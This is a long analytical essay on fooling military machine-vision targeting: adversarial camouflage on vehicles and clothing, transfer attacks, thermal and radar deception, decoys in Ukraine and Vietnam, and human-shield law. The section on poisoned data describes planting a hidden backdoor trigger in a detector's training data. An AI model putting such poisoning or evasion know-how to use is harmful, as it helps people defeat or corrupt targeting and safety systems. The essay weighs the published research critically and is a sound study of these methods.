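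Covering the whole vehicle avoids relying on one flat panel, but a colour change that helps from one angle can hurt from another, so the adjustments cancel out, as Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*. Distance also affects the calculation, because a close view shows many points of the paintwork and a distant one only a few. Their method prioritises the angles where hiding is hardest and removes the conflicts between angles. In a driving simulator, it raised the success rate over earlier methods by an average of 13.46% across distances and 11.03% across angles, but these figures do not show how often the painted car escaped detection. They also report that real-world experiments confirmed the method's practicality.

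### What the deceiver has to know

To calculate which way to change each pixel to mislead a detector, the deceiver needs a model. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia carried an unencrypted computer, so captured wreckage may supply one. Otherwise the deceiver has to train a substitute, compute a pattern against it, and hope the pattern also works on the enemy's detector, which is called transfer.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this lack of knowledge weakens an attack. They trained a simple network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, until it labelled 73% of them correctly. They then attacked it, varying how much the attacker knew.

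| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Guessing would score about 10%, so even an attacker who knew nothing about the model reduced its accuracy to little better than chance. When the researchers blurred the substitute's training images to imitate an enemy with a different camera, accuracy under attack was still only 20%, so keeping the model secret gave only limited protection.

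The linear example also helps explain transfer, where a pattern computed against one detector works on another. Suppose a second detector has weights of the same size, and a share $q$ of them have the same sign as the first detector's. The pattern then lowers the second detector's score by about $2q - 1$ times as much as it lowers the first's. It has half as much effect if the signs agree on three-quarters of the pixels, and none if they agree on only half. Models with similar training are likely to agree on far more than half, which fits the failures they shared on objects at odd angles.

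The CIFAR-10 experiment provides little evidence about paint, however, because the attack changed all the pixels of an image after the camera had taken it. An enemy who can do that already has access to the deployer's computers, and Zhang and colleagues point out that he could do more harm there in other ways. They also warn that results from a simple network and a simple set of images may not be representative.

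### Clothes at close range

Clothes suit the method better than a patch because they cover most of the body from every side. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports the strongest recent results. Wang, Long and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, dressed a digital human figure in a patterned T-shirt and trousers and placed it in street scenes in sun, rain, dusk and darkness. YOLOv5, a predecessor of YOLOv8, missed the figure 97.5% of the time, compared with 12.8% when the figure wore randomly generated camouflage. The average miss rate across ten detectors was 86.2%.

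Much of the effect comes from covering more of the body. One older patch, worn on part of the clothing, produced a miss rate of 12.6%, no higher than that of random camouflage. When Wang and colleagues repeated the patch over the whole outfit, the miss rate rose to 62.1%. The same change raised another patch's miss rate from 41.2% to 94.6%.

Distance weakens the effect quickly, and the comparison with random camouflage shows by how much:

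| Distance to camera | Misses with the computed pattern | Misses with random camouflage | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 95.9% | 16.8% | 79 |
| 4.5 m | 94.4% | 24.0% | 70 |
| 6.0 m | 93.0% | 30.1% | 63 |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 30.1% | 42 |
| 9.0 m | 60.8% | 32.2% | 29 |

These results are simulated, but Wang and colleagues also had the clothes made and filmed people wearing them indoors and outdoors. The clothes defeated the detector more than 90% of the time from most directions, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The main text does not give the number of wearers or the number of frames used to calculate the percentages, but the difference from ordinary camouflage in this physical test is too large to dismiss.

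The distances are a greater problem for a soldier. Nine metres is a realistic range for a camera at a gate or a ground robot like the one the Marines approached in their box. A drone searching a field is that close only in the last moment of an attack, because at 15 metres a second it covers nine metres in 0.6 seconds.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed the clothes in *VFACamou* with drones in mind. They computed patterns for digital people in many poses, at several sizes and under varied lighting. Training on several sizes raised the success rate from 59% to 93% against Faster R-CNN, the detector they had computed the pattern for. The simulated camera pointed only 2 to 18 degrees downward, roughly the view from a low, distant drone, and was never overhead.

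In the physical test, a drone filmed one person outdoors in a printed long-sleeved shirt and trousers while the pose, angle and distance changed. The researchers ran the video through five detectors and counted the frames in which each one missed the person. The paper says the pattern remained effective, but it reports the rates only in a chart and gives no results for the same person in ordinary clothes, so any frame in which the detector would have missed the person anyway counts as a success. The paper also says the clothes make people harder for humans to detect, but it tested this without human observers, using a measure of how well the colours match the surroundings, which rose from 64% to 75%.

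A clothing pattern computed against one detector can also work against others, but how well is hard to predict. The pattern that Wang and colleagues computed against YOLOv8 caused miss rates of 75.8% in YOLOv5, 63.2% in the newer YOLO26 and 97.2% in FCOS, a detector of a different design. In digital tests by Yan and colleagues, a pattern computed against Faster R-CNN worked against YOLOv8 66.1% of the time, almost exactly as often as the pattern they had computed against YOLOv8 itself. But their YOLOv8 pattern worked against YOLOv9 only 13.6% of the time. A deceiver who doesn't know which detector he faces therefore can't tell in advance whether a pattern will work often or rarely.

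Most early computed patterns were garish, so a soldier wearing one would be hidden from the software but conspicuous to people. *AdvTiles* and *VFACamou* both aim for patterns closer to military camouflage. So does *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, which takes its colours from existing camouflage palettes and computes only the shapes. Its tests used average precision, which summarises how well a detector finds and outlines objects; a perfect detector scores 1. On computer-generated people wearing random camouflage, the detector scored between 0.59 and 0.70, depending on the palette. With computed shapes in the same colours, it scored between 0.26 and 0.29.

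The pattern, computed against YOLOv10, also lowered the scores of detectors from the YOLOv9, 10, 11 and 12 families, by 0.37 on average (0.18 to 0.51 for individual models). But repainting the same shapes in a different palette removed most of the effect, so a unit could not simply recolour one pattern for forest, desert and town. The paper reports no physical tests and explicitly does not claim that the pattern works outside a computer.

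### Vehicles from the air

A vehicle has more surface than a person, but drones look for it from much further away. The most thoroughly documented physical test used a Jeep in the Mojave Desert. Zhang, Hartnett and their co-authors describe it in both the RAND report and a technical paper, so the two count as one piece of evidence. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper, is the harsher of the two.

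The researchers started with digital attacks on four versions of Faster R-CNN, three of which they had trained further on overhead images from satellites, aircraft or a low-flying drone. Pasting a large computed patch into test images cut the drone version's average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random patch of the same size left it at 0.71. The aircraft version's score fell from 0.45 to zero, but a random patch cut it to 0.27 just by covering part of the picture.

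The researchers then printed the patches, the main ones 1.2 metres square, and fixed them to the Jeep or laid them along its route. A professional photographer flew a drone behind the Jeep, mostly at about 120 metres, and recorded 22 videos. The researchers found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

The RAND report gives slightly more favourable results for the patches. In frames taken from about 30 metres up, a detector marked the Jeep as two objects instead of one, but this effect disappeared at greater heights. Marking the Jeep twice would not hide it from a weapon searching for targets.

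Hartnett and colleagues checked whether their own mistake had caused the failure. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches confused the detectors, so the printing had preserved the pattern. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, so the desert setting was not the cause. But a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached did not confuse the detectors.

Scale is the main suspected cause. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a square patch 160 pixels wide would be 48 metres across. The printed version was 40 times smaller. In another digital test, shrinking either the patch or the background image to 89.5% of its size was enough to cancel the effect.

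The linear detector helps to explain why. Suppose the pattern darkens one small square and lightens the next because their weights have opposite signs. Once the camera is so far away that both squares fall within one pixel, the pixel records their average and the changes cancel out. The camera still records coarse shapes, but these leave fewer ways to influence the score.

From this Zhang and colleagues concluded that a patch against high-altitude surveillance might have to be at least as big as a football field, too big for anything that moves. They also argued that even if a pattern worked in 99% of video frames, the detector would identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average (one frame in a hundred at 30 frames a second), often enough for software to follow it. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the detections would probably come in clusters with longer gaps between them, but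 a moving truck would still have trouble staying hidden for a whole journey.

They concluded that attacks of this kind are hard to design and field, and that combining several sensors would weaken them further. They also found that cheaper and more practical methods often exist. A crew can use a tarpaulin, for example, without knowing which detector the enemy has.

The trial is weaker evidence for this verdict than the wording of Hartnett and colleagues suggests. Changes in size were probably the problem, but only one of the patches was computed to tolerate them. The patches also worked by drawing false detections onto themselves and away from their neighbours, and Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that it makes little practical sense to put such a patch on the vehicle one wants to hide. The detectors were not especially good either. The trial therefore shows only that a competent team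 with a modest budget failed in 2022. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that much greater resources would not have changed the result, but they call this a conjecture.

Their scenario also differs from most of the drone war in Ukraine. Its surveillance system watches from a great distance, whereas an attack drone flies towards its target, and the patch grows in its view until the fine detail returns. Shrestha and colleagues simulated cameras 19 to 63 metres up. From almost directly above, their decal made one segmentation model lose the vehicle in 69% of cases below 30 metres, but only 4% above 50 metres. A decal could in principle fail to prevent a drone from finding a truck, then break the drone's lock in the last seconds. By then the drone is pointing at the truck, and nobody has published a test of whether losing sight of it so late would make the drone miss.

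Even at those heights, the decal had very little effect on the type of software that most drones carry. The four detectors in the same simulation, including a small version of YOLOv8, missed between 2.9% and 6.8% of the vehicles they had previously found. With an ordinary design of the same size, they missed between 1.1% and 4.9%, so the computed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points. In the illustrated cases where the pattern worked, the detection score fell to between 0.42 and 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5. A deployer could recover those vehicles by lowering the threshold to 0.4, but would get more false alarms.

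Segmentation models did much worse. One model's miss rate was nearly 60 percentage points higher with the computed decal than with the ordinary one. Results for one kind of software are therefore a poor guide to another. Results without an ordinary decal for comparison are also a poor guide, because part of a computed pattern's apparent effect may come from putting anything at all on the roof.

### What ink can reproduce

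Printers cannot produce every colour a computer can calculate. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found the printed colours about 46% less vivid on average than the requested ones. They then computed one pattern from an idealised set of colours and another from the set their printer had produced.

The effect of the restriction depended on the target model. Over three repetitions, the printable pattern did better against three of six conventional segmentation models, but worse against two of the four detectors and a segmentation model that takes text instructions. Neither the vividness nor the number of colours accounted for the difference. Three random palettes of equal size, with matching brightness and vividness but different hues, had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% against the same model.

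Together with Fraunhofer's repainting result, this suggests that the exact colours matter in ways no one can yet predict by eye. Mud, fading and a different batch of paint all change colours, but neither group tested them. Ordinary changes in light had less effect in the simulation, where success ranged from 10.8% in the evening to 17.4% in the morning.

For a physical test, Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each view with and without the decal, from distances scaled to match a drone's height. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, the decal never hid the vehicle from the detector. With no successes in $n$ independent trials, the highest success rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is

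$$1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which for 21 trials is 13.3%. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the experiment could not tell a pattern that failed to transfer from one that worked as well as predicted. If the true rate were 12.1%, zero successes in 21 trials would still happen about 7% of the time. The photographs came from only seven camera positions, and with seven independent trials the figure would be about 40%. The authors make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

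Tests on real vehicles have produced conflicting results. Shrestha and colleagues cite work by Du and others, who put patches on and near cars and reported that the attack also worked physically. They also cite Woo and Lee, who found a large gap between digital and physical results for vehicles seen from the air. On balance, the evidence gives reason to doubt that a patch would work on a moving truck, while large, coarse patterns on parked aircraft are more plausible. None of it shows that the stripes on Russian KamAZ trucks were computed, and paint might confuse a detector simply because it differs from the training data, which requires no computation.

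### Heat and radar

In the infrared, the deceiver has to compute a pattern of warm and cool areas. The Fraunhofer paper describes earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, who put aerogel, a very light insulating material, into clothes in a blocky pattern like a QR code. The clothes misled thermal detectors even when the wearer moved. Wang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers on clothes meant to defeat visible-light and thermal cameras at the same time. Such clothes only have to rearrange the body's heat, whereas a plain thermal cover has to hide all of it.

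A combatant trying to fool radar has to change the echo. Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, small three-sided metal shapes that send a radar pulse straight back. A reflector 30 centimetres wide can look as bright on radar as an object of 500 square metres. Placing them on vehicles in simulated radar images cut a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, but scattering them at random had no effect. After the researchers retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its average precision recovered to 56%.

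They thought the tactic was a poor one in any case, because a bright spot on a radar image attracts attention and may lead the deployer to send a camera for a closer look. Transmitters that insert false echoes into the image could deceive both human analysts and software, so there is little reason to use a pattern that deceives only the software.

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Adversarial patterns exploit errors a detector already makes, while poisoning the training data creates new ones, for instance by labelling pictures of launchers as farm machinery. Crude poisoning makes the detector worse in general, which the deployer will probably notice in testing.

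A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is more selective. The detector behaves normally until a particular mark appears, and then makes the error the deceiver chose. The linear detector again shows the idea. Let $z$ be 1 if a certain mark is in the image and 0 if it is not, and suppose that in the poisoned examples trucks with the mark have the label "not a truck". Training will then tend to produce a score like

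$$S = b + \sum_i w_i x_i - cz,$$

with a large positive $c$. In every ordinary test image $z$ is 0, so the extra term vanishes and the test results look excellent. On the day of the attack the deceiver paints the mark on his trucks, and the scores drop by $c$.

Outdoors, a trigger could be more dependable than an adversarial pattern, because the deceiver decides in advance what the model will react to and doesn't have to discover which fine details cause it to make mistakes. He can choose a large, plain shape that stays recognizable despite distance, poor printing and a cheap camera, and so avoid much of the scale problem that may have made the patches fail in the Mojave.

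The difficulty is getting access. Free code, ready-trained models, newly added footage, or a bribed or careless worker who labels the images could all provide it. The deceiver can also influence the footage without access to the enemy's computers, because his own vehicles appear in it. An army could paint the same white band on every truck for months so that the enemy's detector comes to rely on it, then remove the band before an offensive. This tampering would be much weaker, because the deceiver controls the pictures but not the labels, and the detector would still learn whatever else the trucks had in common.

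Frequent retraining helps detectors recognize striped trucks, but it also makes the training data easier to poison. The faster new footage from the front is used for retraining, the less time anyone has to check its source and contents.

Researchers have built backdoors into object detectors in the laboratory. The title of *Detector Collapse*, a 2024 paper cited by Yan and colleagues, describes the effects as "catastrophic overload or blindness", roughly a flood of false alarms or a general failure to detect. No confirmed case of a poisoned detector in a fielded weapon appears to be public. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a successful trigger would look like an ordinary miss, and an army that found a poisoned detector in its own drones would have good reason to keep it secret.

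## What do decoys cost the side that shoots at them?

The side that shoots at a decoy loses a munition and the time somebody spends looking at the decoy. Whether the decoy is worth building depends mainly on how much it and the munition cost. A decoy that seldom works can still pay for itself if the munition is an air-defence missile worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most decoys cost more than they waste when the munition is a $400 drone, so they are worth building only if they also save real equipment.

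The builder of a decoy needs no access to the enemy's training data and no computed pattern. To fool a machine, he has to reproduce only the features that the detector weighs. If a linear detector gives feature $j$ the weight $w_j$, a real launcher outscores its dummy by

$$S_{\text{real}} - S_{\text{dummy}} = \sum_j w_j\,(f_j^{\text{real}} - f_j^{\text{dummy}}),$$

where $f_j$ is the strength of the feature in each. A difference in a feature with zero weight costs the dummy nothing. A visible-light camera doesn't record heat, so a plywood launcher can be stone cold and keep its score. A person looking at the same picture may wonder why no wheel tracks lead up to it.

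### Animals and urine on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

The US military learned this before trained detectors existed. From late 1967, its Igloo White programme monitored the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos. Aircraft and ground teams planted about 20,000 sensors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). Most picked up sound or ground vibration, and the "people sniffer" reacted to chemicals in sweat and urine. Aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two IBM computers matched each one to a place on the trail.

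Every five minutes the computers printed recent sensor activity for the officers on duty. When the sensors along a road went off one after another, an officer calculated the vehicles' speed by dividing the distance between sensors by the time between signals. He estimated the number of vehicles from how long each sensor stayed active. He might report five trucks heading north at 17 km/h. Bombers then attacked a whole zone, because the sensors could not locate individual trucks.

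A decoy in this chain had to produce the right signals in the right order, whatever it looked like. If two sensors stand 250 metres apart, a truck moving at 17 km/h takes about 53 seconds to get from one to the other. Animals driven up the trail also set off the vibration sensors in sequence, at a pace that would suit men on foot. A tape of engine noise played beside one microphone produces no such sequence, so it would imitate a truck park better than a convoy.

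The North Vietnamese used all of these tricks, and hung urine in the trees to fool the people sniffers. It is less clear how well the tricks worked. Political scientist Matthew Bolton wrote in 2020 for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control that they led "computerized bombers" to attack phantom guerrillas. Air & Space Forces Magazine says only that the North Vietnamese tried to induce false reports. Bolton's phrase also leaves out the officers who read the printouts, although they had little else to go on. In early 1968, pilots went to look at only a small share of the targets these officers reported.

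Nobody can now work out how many bombs the tricks wasted, because wind, thunder and frogs also set off the sensors and the results of the bombing are disputed. The US Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 20,000 trucks in the dry season of 1970–71, more than the American embassy believed North Vietnam owned. US intelligence agencies discounted pilots' claims by 75%, but an Air Force historian later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported.

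### Mannequins, launchers and tanks

Photographs that appeared in November 2026 show pickup trucks beside roads in occupied Ukraine, carrying mannequins in uniforms and helmets with mock machine guns. They imitate the mobile firing groups that Russia uses to protect its supply convoys from drones. A Ukrainian monitoring channel also reported roadside dugouts with mannequins inside. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* links the mannequins to the Hornet-2, an American drone that can identify targets by itself, according to Russian military bloggers. UNN adds that there is no reliable data on whether the mannequins work.

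The connection with machine vision is a guess. Analysts at the Ukrainian portal Militarnyi proposed it after seeing the pictures, and no Russian source has stated the purpose. Russian troops were also using mannequins well before anyone suggested they were meant to fool software. UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів*, from October 2024, describes uniformed dummies lined up in a wood, apparently to fool pilots of FPV (first-person-view) drones, who steer by the drone's video. A detector could well classify a mannequin as a soldier, because it has a person's outline and a soldier's clothes, but a thermal camera would show it at the temperature of the surrounding air.

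Mannequins may also protect real soldiers who play dead. Keir Giles of the think tank Chatham House pointed out that Russian soldiers often do this when an FPV drone appears, and that dummies could make pilots doubt whether they are attacking the right target. A pilot who has wasted a few drones on mannequins wants more evidence before he attacks, and may then pass over a living man who is lying still.

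The dummies that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found are clearly aimed at people. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, from December 2026, describes a dummy launcher standing in plain view near better-hidden weapons. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for the gun and may find the dummy first. In another case, Russian troops disguised a damaged tank as the one that had just fired and hid the working tank in a shelter nearby. Both tricks rely on the searcher stopping once he finds something that looks like the weapon that fired. A detector keeps searching after its first find, but it has no information that a gun was fired, and it may still miss the hidden weapon.

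Ukraine also builds replicas of the Patriot air-defence system from wood, metal and salvaged equipment. They look real to reconnaissance drones overhead, according to a report by US soldiers attached to a command that studies the war. By the time the Russians identify a replica, "it has served its purpose", in the words of the report quoted by Stars and Stripes (2026), because the delay has given the real Patriot time to fire or move. Новини Донбасу's *РФ використовує манекени проти FPV-дронів ЗСУ на фронті* mentions a Russian Lancet drone that hit a mock Leopard 2A6 tank in the Sumy region.

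The decoy builder has another feature to copy for each extra sensor the attacker uses. Defense One (2025) reported that the Chinese firm JX Gauss was advertising full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) reports that some of the Chinese-made inflatables Russia uses also imitate heat and radio emissions, according to the manufacturers' advertisements.

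Mockingbird, a decoy system from the Ukrainian firm Clarum, uses no physical dummy. It records radio signals and replays them to imitate radars, command posts or columns of armour. Clarum argues that experienced Russian drone operators can spot a decoy that emits no radio signals. This is plausible, though Clarum has a commercial interest in saying so. The company says Mockingbird has passed combat tests in Ukraine, but it has published no independent measurements, according to TechRadar's *'Make them see what isn't there'*.

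### Foam drones that look like Shaheds on radar

Russia's decoy drones are the clearest case of copying one feature and neglecting the rest. The Gerbera is made of foam and the Parodiya of wood. Each carries a Luneburg lens, a ball of layered material that focuses a radar wave onto a reflector and sends it back where it came from. For an ideal lens of radius $r$ and a radar of wavelength $\lambda$, the apparent size on radar is

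$$\sigma = \frac{4\pi^3 r^4}{\lambda^2}.$$

With a radius of 5 cm and a wavelength of 3 cm, this comes to about 0.86 m², roughly the same as a metal ball a metre across. Doubling the radius makes the return 16 times larger. On a radar screen, the decoy looks enough like an armed Shahed, the long-range attack drone it accompanies, for defenders to treat it as a threat.

In October 2025, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman said about 40% of the drones in Russian attacks were decoys, according to Censor.NET's *Enemy uses 60% Shaheds and 40% decoy drones in attacks*. Some media reports have said half. Both figures are probably too high now. Russia launched just over 1,900 long-range drones in the week of 22–28 November 2026, and 1,126 of them were jet-powered Shaheds, by the Ukrainian General Staff's count in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Decoys and ordinary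 Shaheds together made up the remaining 41% or so. Ukraine shot down or jammed 91% of these, roughly 700 drones, but the General Staff did not say how many were decoys.

Jet-powered Shaheds make foam decoy drones less effective. Radar measures speed directly, so a slow decoy can pass for an ordinary Shahed but not for a jet that reaches 600 km/h.

Ignoring the decoys is dangerous because they can carry explosives, as the Air Force spokesman warned. Russia has since developed the Gerbera into a larger attack drone, the Gerbera-2. It has a 25 kg warhead and a range of 1,200 km, according to Ukrainian military intelligence in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*.

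Few of the decoys in use certainly face a machine classifier:

| Decoy | What it imitates | Who or what has to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, urine and tapes, Vietnam | Vibration, smell, sound | Sensors and computers, then human analysts |
| Front-line mannequins, 2024–25 | A soldier's appearance | FPV pilots |
| Roadside mannequins, November 2026 | A firing post's appearance | Human pilots, and possibly the Hornet-2's software |
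| Dummy launcher and damaged tank, December 2026 | Appearance and likely position | Human drone operators |
| Gerbera and Parodiya | Radar return | Radar processing, then mostly human crews |

The evidence that decoys work therefore comes mostly from deceived people, as it did when Serbian dummies drew NATO's bombs in Kosovo in 1999.

### When does a decoy pay?

Suppose 10 real trucks and 10 decoys stand along a road. The detector recognises each real truck with probability 0.9 and accepts each decoy with probability 0.8, and the weapon fires one shot at everything it accepts. The expected number of shots is

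$$10 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.8 = 17,$$

of which 8, or 47%, hit decoys.

If every shot hits, destroying 9 trucks now takes the deployer 17 shots instead of 9, or 89% more shots per truck.

A decoy costs the side that shoots at it more than it costs the deceiver if it draws more than $d/c$ shots, where $d$ is the price of the decoy and $c$ is the price of a shot. Most of the prices below come from *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) by Édouard Maurin, who sells decoys. The $500,000 missile represents his range of several hundred thousand to several million dollars. The $300 dummy represents the cheapest inflatable aircraft in El Español's report, which cost a few hundred dollars.

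| Decoy | Weapon that attacks it | Shots the decoy must draw to cover its price |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy drone, $10,000 at most | Air-defence missile, $500,000 | 0.02 |
| Decoy drone, $10,000 at most | Sting interceptor drone, $2,500 | 4 |
| Inflatable armoured vehicle, $10,000 | Javelin anti-tank missile, $216,717 | 0.05 |
| Inflatable armoured vehicle, $10,000 | FPV drone with thermal camera, $2,500 | 4 |
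| Dummy, $300 | Basic FPV drone, $400 | 0.75 |

Gerbera decoys break even if one in fifty draws a missile. Against Ukraine's Sting interceptors, a Gerbera has to use up four to break even, which is why these cheap interceptors matter so much. The margin is even thinner for decoys on the ground. Good inflatable vehicles cost between $10,000 and $100,000, while a drone that attacks them costs $400, not counting its explosive or any special sensor.

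Decoys waste more drones when the drones often miss. If a drone hits with probability $h$ and the crew keeps attacking until one does, a decoy mistaken for a real target draws $1/h$ drones on average. If 80% of decoys are mistaken for real targets and a drone costs $400, each decoy wastes an average of about $2,130 when the hit rate is 15%, but only about $430 when it is 75%. The ranges that soldiers and manufacturers gave CSIS include the lower rate for drones without terminal guidance and the higher rate for drones with it. So software that makes drones more accurate also makes decoys a worse investment, even if it can't distinguish them from real targets.

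All of this assumes the deployer has unlimited drones. If he has only 10 and spreads them at random over the 17 objects his detector has accepted, he destroys about 5.3 real trucks, instead of the 9 he would have destroyed without the decoys. The 10 decoys have saved 3.7 trucks. If a truck is worth $50,000, each decoy has saved its owner about $18,500, whatever the drones cost. With unlimited drones, the deployer would destroy all 9 trucks anyway. Decoys are therefore most valuable against an enemy who is short of ammunition, or short of time before the trucks drive off.

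In air defence, the calculation must also include the damage an armed drone could do if the defender holds fire. If a drone is armed with probability $s$ and would do damage $L$, and an interceptor costs $c$ and always hits, shooting is worthwhile when $sL > c$. If $L$ is $1 million, an invented figure, a $500,000 missile is worth firing only if the drone is more likely than not to be armed. A $2,500 Sting is worth using if the chance is above 0.25%. A commander with enough Stings can therefore shoot at every drone and has little need to know which are decoys.

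Having enough Stings is difficult because Russia launches so many drones, and an interceptor sent after a foam decoy can't be used against an armed drone. Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones between January and October 2026, according to Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*. In May, when launches were the heaviest of the first half of the year, Russia sent 8,100 long-range drones, and Ukrainian interceptors brought down more than 3,500 drones of all types.

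Money is also a poor measure of a shot that hits the wrong thing altogether, since some false alarms fall on civilians.

### Deceiving the whole chain

Maurin wants armies to do more than make the enemy waste expensive munitions on cheap decoys. He argues that drones and sensors now cover the battlefield so thoroughly that hiding alone no longer protects troops on the move. He therefore thinks deception should target not only the enemy commander but also the enemy's entire automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, including its speed.

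He judges a deception by whether the enemy spends more than the deceiver and whether it gives the deceiver freedom to act. A decoy that fails the first test can still pass the second, for example by opening a gap for a real attack. Many false signals might hide the real ones. He thinks the best deception would use decoys, radio traffic and feints to support one consistent story, so that the enemy reasons its own way to the decision the deceiver wants. Soviet and Russian theorists call this reflexive control.

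Maurin's experience supports the part of this that concerns humans. On 5 January 2025, in a command post at Pokrovsk, he faked a radio call for help from a trench that the Russians might already have taken. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person leaving a bunker to check the trench, which revealed who held the position. Maurin also cites Operation Vivaldi of September 2026, in which Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook the settlement of Nove with the help of fake signatures and feints. The corps commander called deception a key factor, but his troops were also jamming Russian drones and striking their pilots, so nobody can say how much the deception contributed.

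Maurin acknowledges that there is no such evidence for the automated half. He calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result" and adds that not every targeting chain is automated. His company, Fog Defence, develops decoys that replicate the signatures of military units, so he has a commercial interest in the proposal. That interest makes his admission more creditable, but it doesn't make the proposal more likely to be true.

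A YOLO-type detector processes a whole video frame at once and takes about as long with twenty trucks in view as with one, so Maurin's suggestion that even a decoy the enemy rejects could use up a classifier's capacity looks doubtful. Flooding such a detector with decoys would put more strain on the supply of drones and on the people who review its output than on the detector itself. A system that sends every detection to a slower program for a second look would be easier to overload.

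He also found no documented use of the disposable emitter his plan most needs on the ground, one that costs a fraction of the price of a $400 drone. Adding transmitters and heat sources to an inflatable tank makes it more convincing across several sensors at once, but also more expensive.

The most important limit, which Maurin concedes, is that once the enemy has identified a decoy, they can add it to the training data, and the detector will learn to label it as a fake. He thinks a new decoy works for an unknown but probably short time. If retraining cuts the chance of accepting each decoy from 0.8 to 0.1, the 10 decoys in the example draw one shot instead of eight, and the wasted share falls from 47% to 10%.

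Someone has to find out that the target was plywood before anyone can retrain the recognition model. This is easy when a second drone films the strike, but harder when the weapon has no radio link and destroys its camera on impact.

Retraining also works best against crude decoys, which differ from the real thing in some way the camera can record. If a dummy truck closely matches a real one, a detector that learns to reject the dummy will also reject some real trucks. For example, if the retrained detector accepts 10% of the dummies and recognises 70% of the trucks, the deployer might waste one shot instead of eight but let two more trucks through. A deceiver can make the detector miss more real trucks by marking them with the features that give away his dummies.

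It is even harder to train a detector to ignore the damaged tank that Russian troops dressed up near the 42nd Brigade, because the detector is right to label it a tank. More pictures of dummies won't help. The deployer has to find out that this particular tank can't fight, perhaps from an engine that never gets warm.

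## What happens when fighters use civilians, or the look of civilians, as cover?

A fighter who uses civilians as cover wants to prevent an attack, whereas a decoy is meant to draw one. If the weapon recognises the civilians and doesn't fire, the fighter escapes attack too. If it fails to recognise them and attacks, they may die with him, and his side can use their deaths against the deployer. Fighters used this tactic long before machine target recognition existed, and in none of the documented cases does anyone appear to have been thinking of software.

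Four different practices are easy to lump together here, and they make different demands on a weapon.

| Practice | What the weapon has to recognise | What a soldier on the spot can also use |
|---|---|---|
| Placing real civilians near a target | Everyone within reach of the blast, including people indoors | Questions to neighbours, a warning, time for people to leave |
| Dressing or acting as a civilian | Which of several people in ordinary clothes is fighting | Identity papers, a search, knowledge of local life |
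| Feigning surrender or injury | A gesture or posture, and whether it is sincere | Orders to drop weapons and lie down, then waiting to see what happens |
| Making a machine see civilians who are not there | That its own detections are false | His eyes |

The last column describes a soldier at the scene. A drone pilot 15 km away has a video feed and at best a loudspeaker, so he lacks most of these advantages too.

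### Real people near a target

A human shield is a civilian or other protected person whose presence someone uses to protect a military target from attack. Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I forbids the practice, whether a commander brings civilians to the target or puts the target among them. Under Article 51(8), one side's breach does not release the other from its duties towards the civilians, including the precautions in Article 57. An ammunition store with families locked inside is still a military objective, but the attacker must count the families when weighing the expected harm against the military advantage, and must look for a way to spare them.

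Some scholars hold that an attack certain to kill the civilians inside a target breaches the principle of distinction itself, however important the target. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) rejects this view because it would let any army protect any target by taking hostages.

Lawyers also disagree about people who choose to shield a target. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the dispute is over whether voluntary shielding counts as doing so. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, someone who physically blocks advancing troops may be taking a direct part, but someone who stands on a factory to deter a bomber creates only a legal obstacle and remains a protected civilian. The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt and others reply that voluntary shields deliberately protect a military target and may do so as effectively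 as an air-defence gun. Israel's Supreme Court took a similar view in 2006 of people who voluntarily shield militants. The ICRC's position seems safer in practice, because if volunteers lost their protection, attackers would have a strong reason to describe frightened neighbours as volunteers.

The dispute makes little difference for an autonomous weapon, because a volunteer and a hostage on the same roof look alike. A soldier might notice a guard at the door, or ask the people why they are there. In November 2006 Israel telephoned a warning to the home of a militant commander in northern Gaza. Neighbours crowded onto the roof, and the Israeli military called off the strike.

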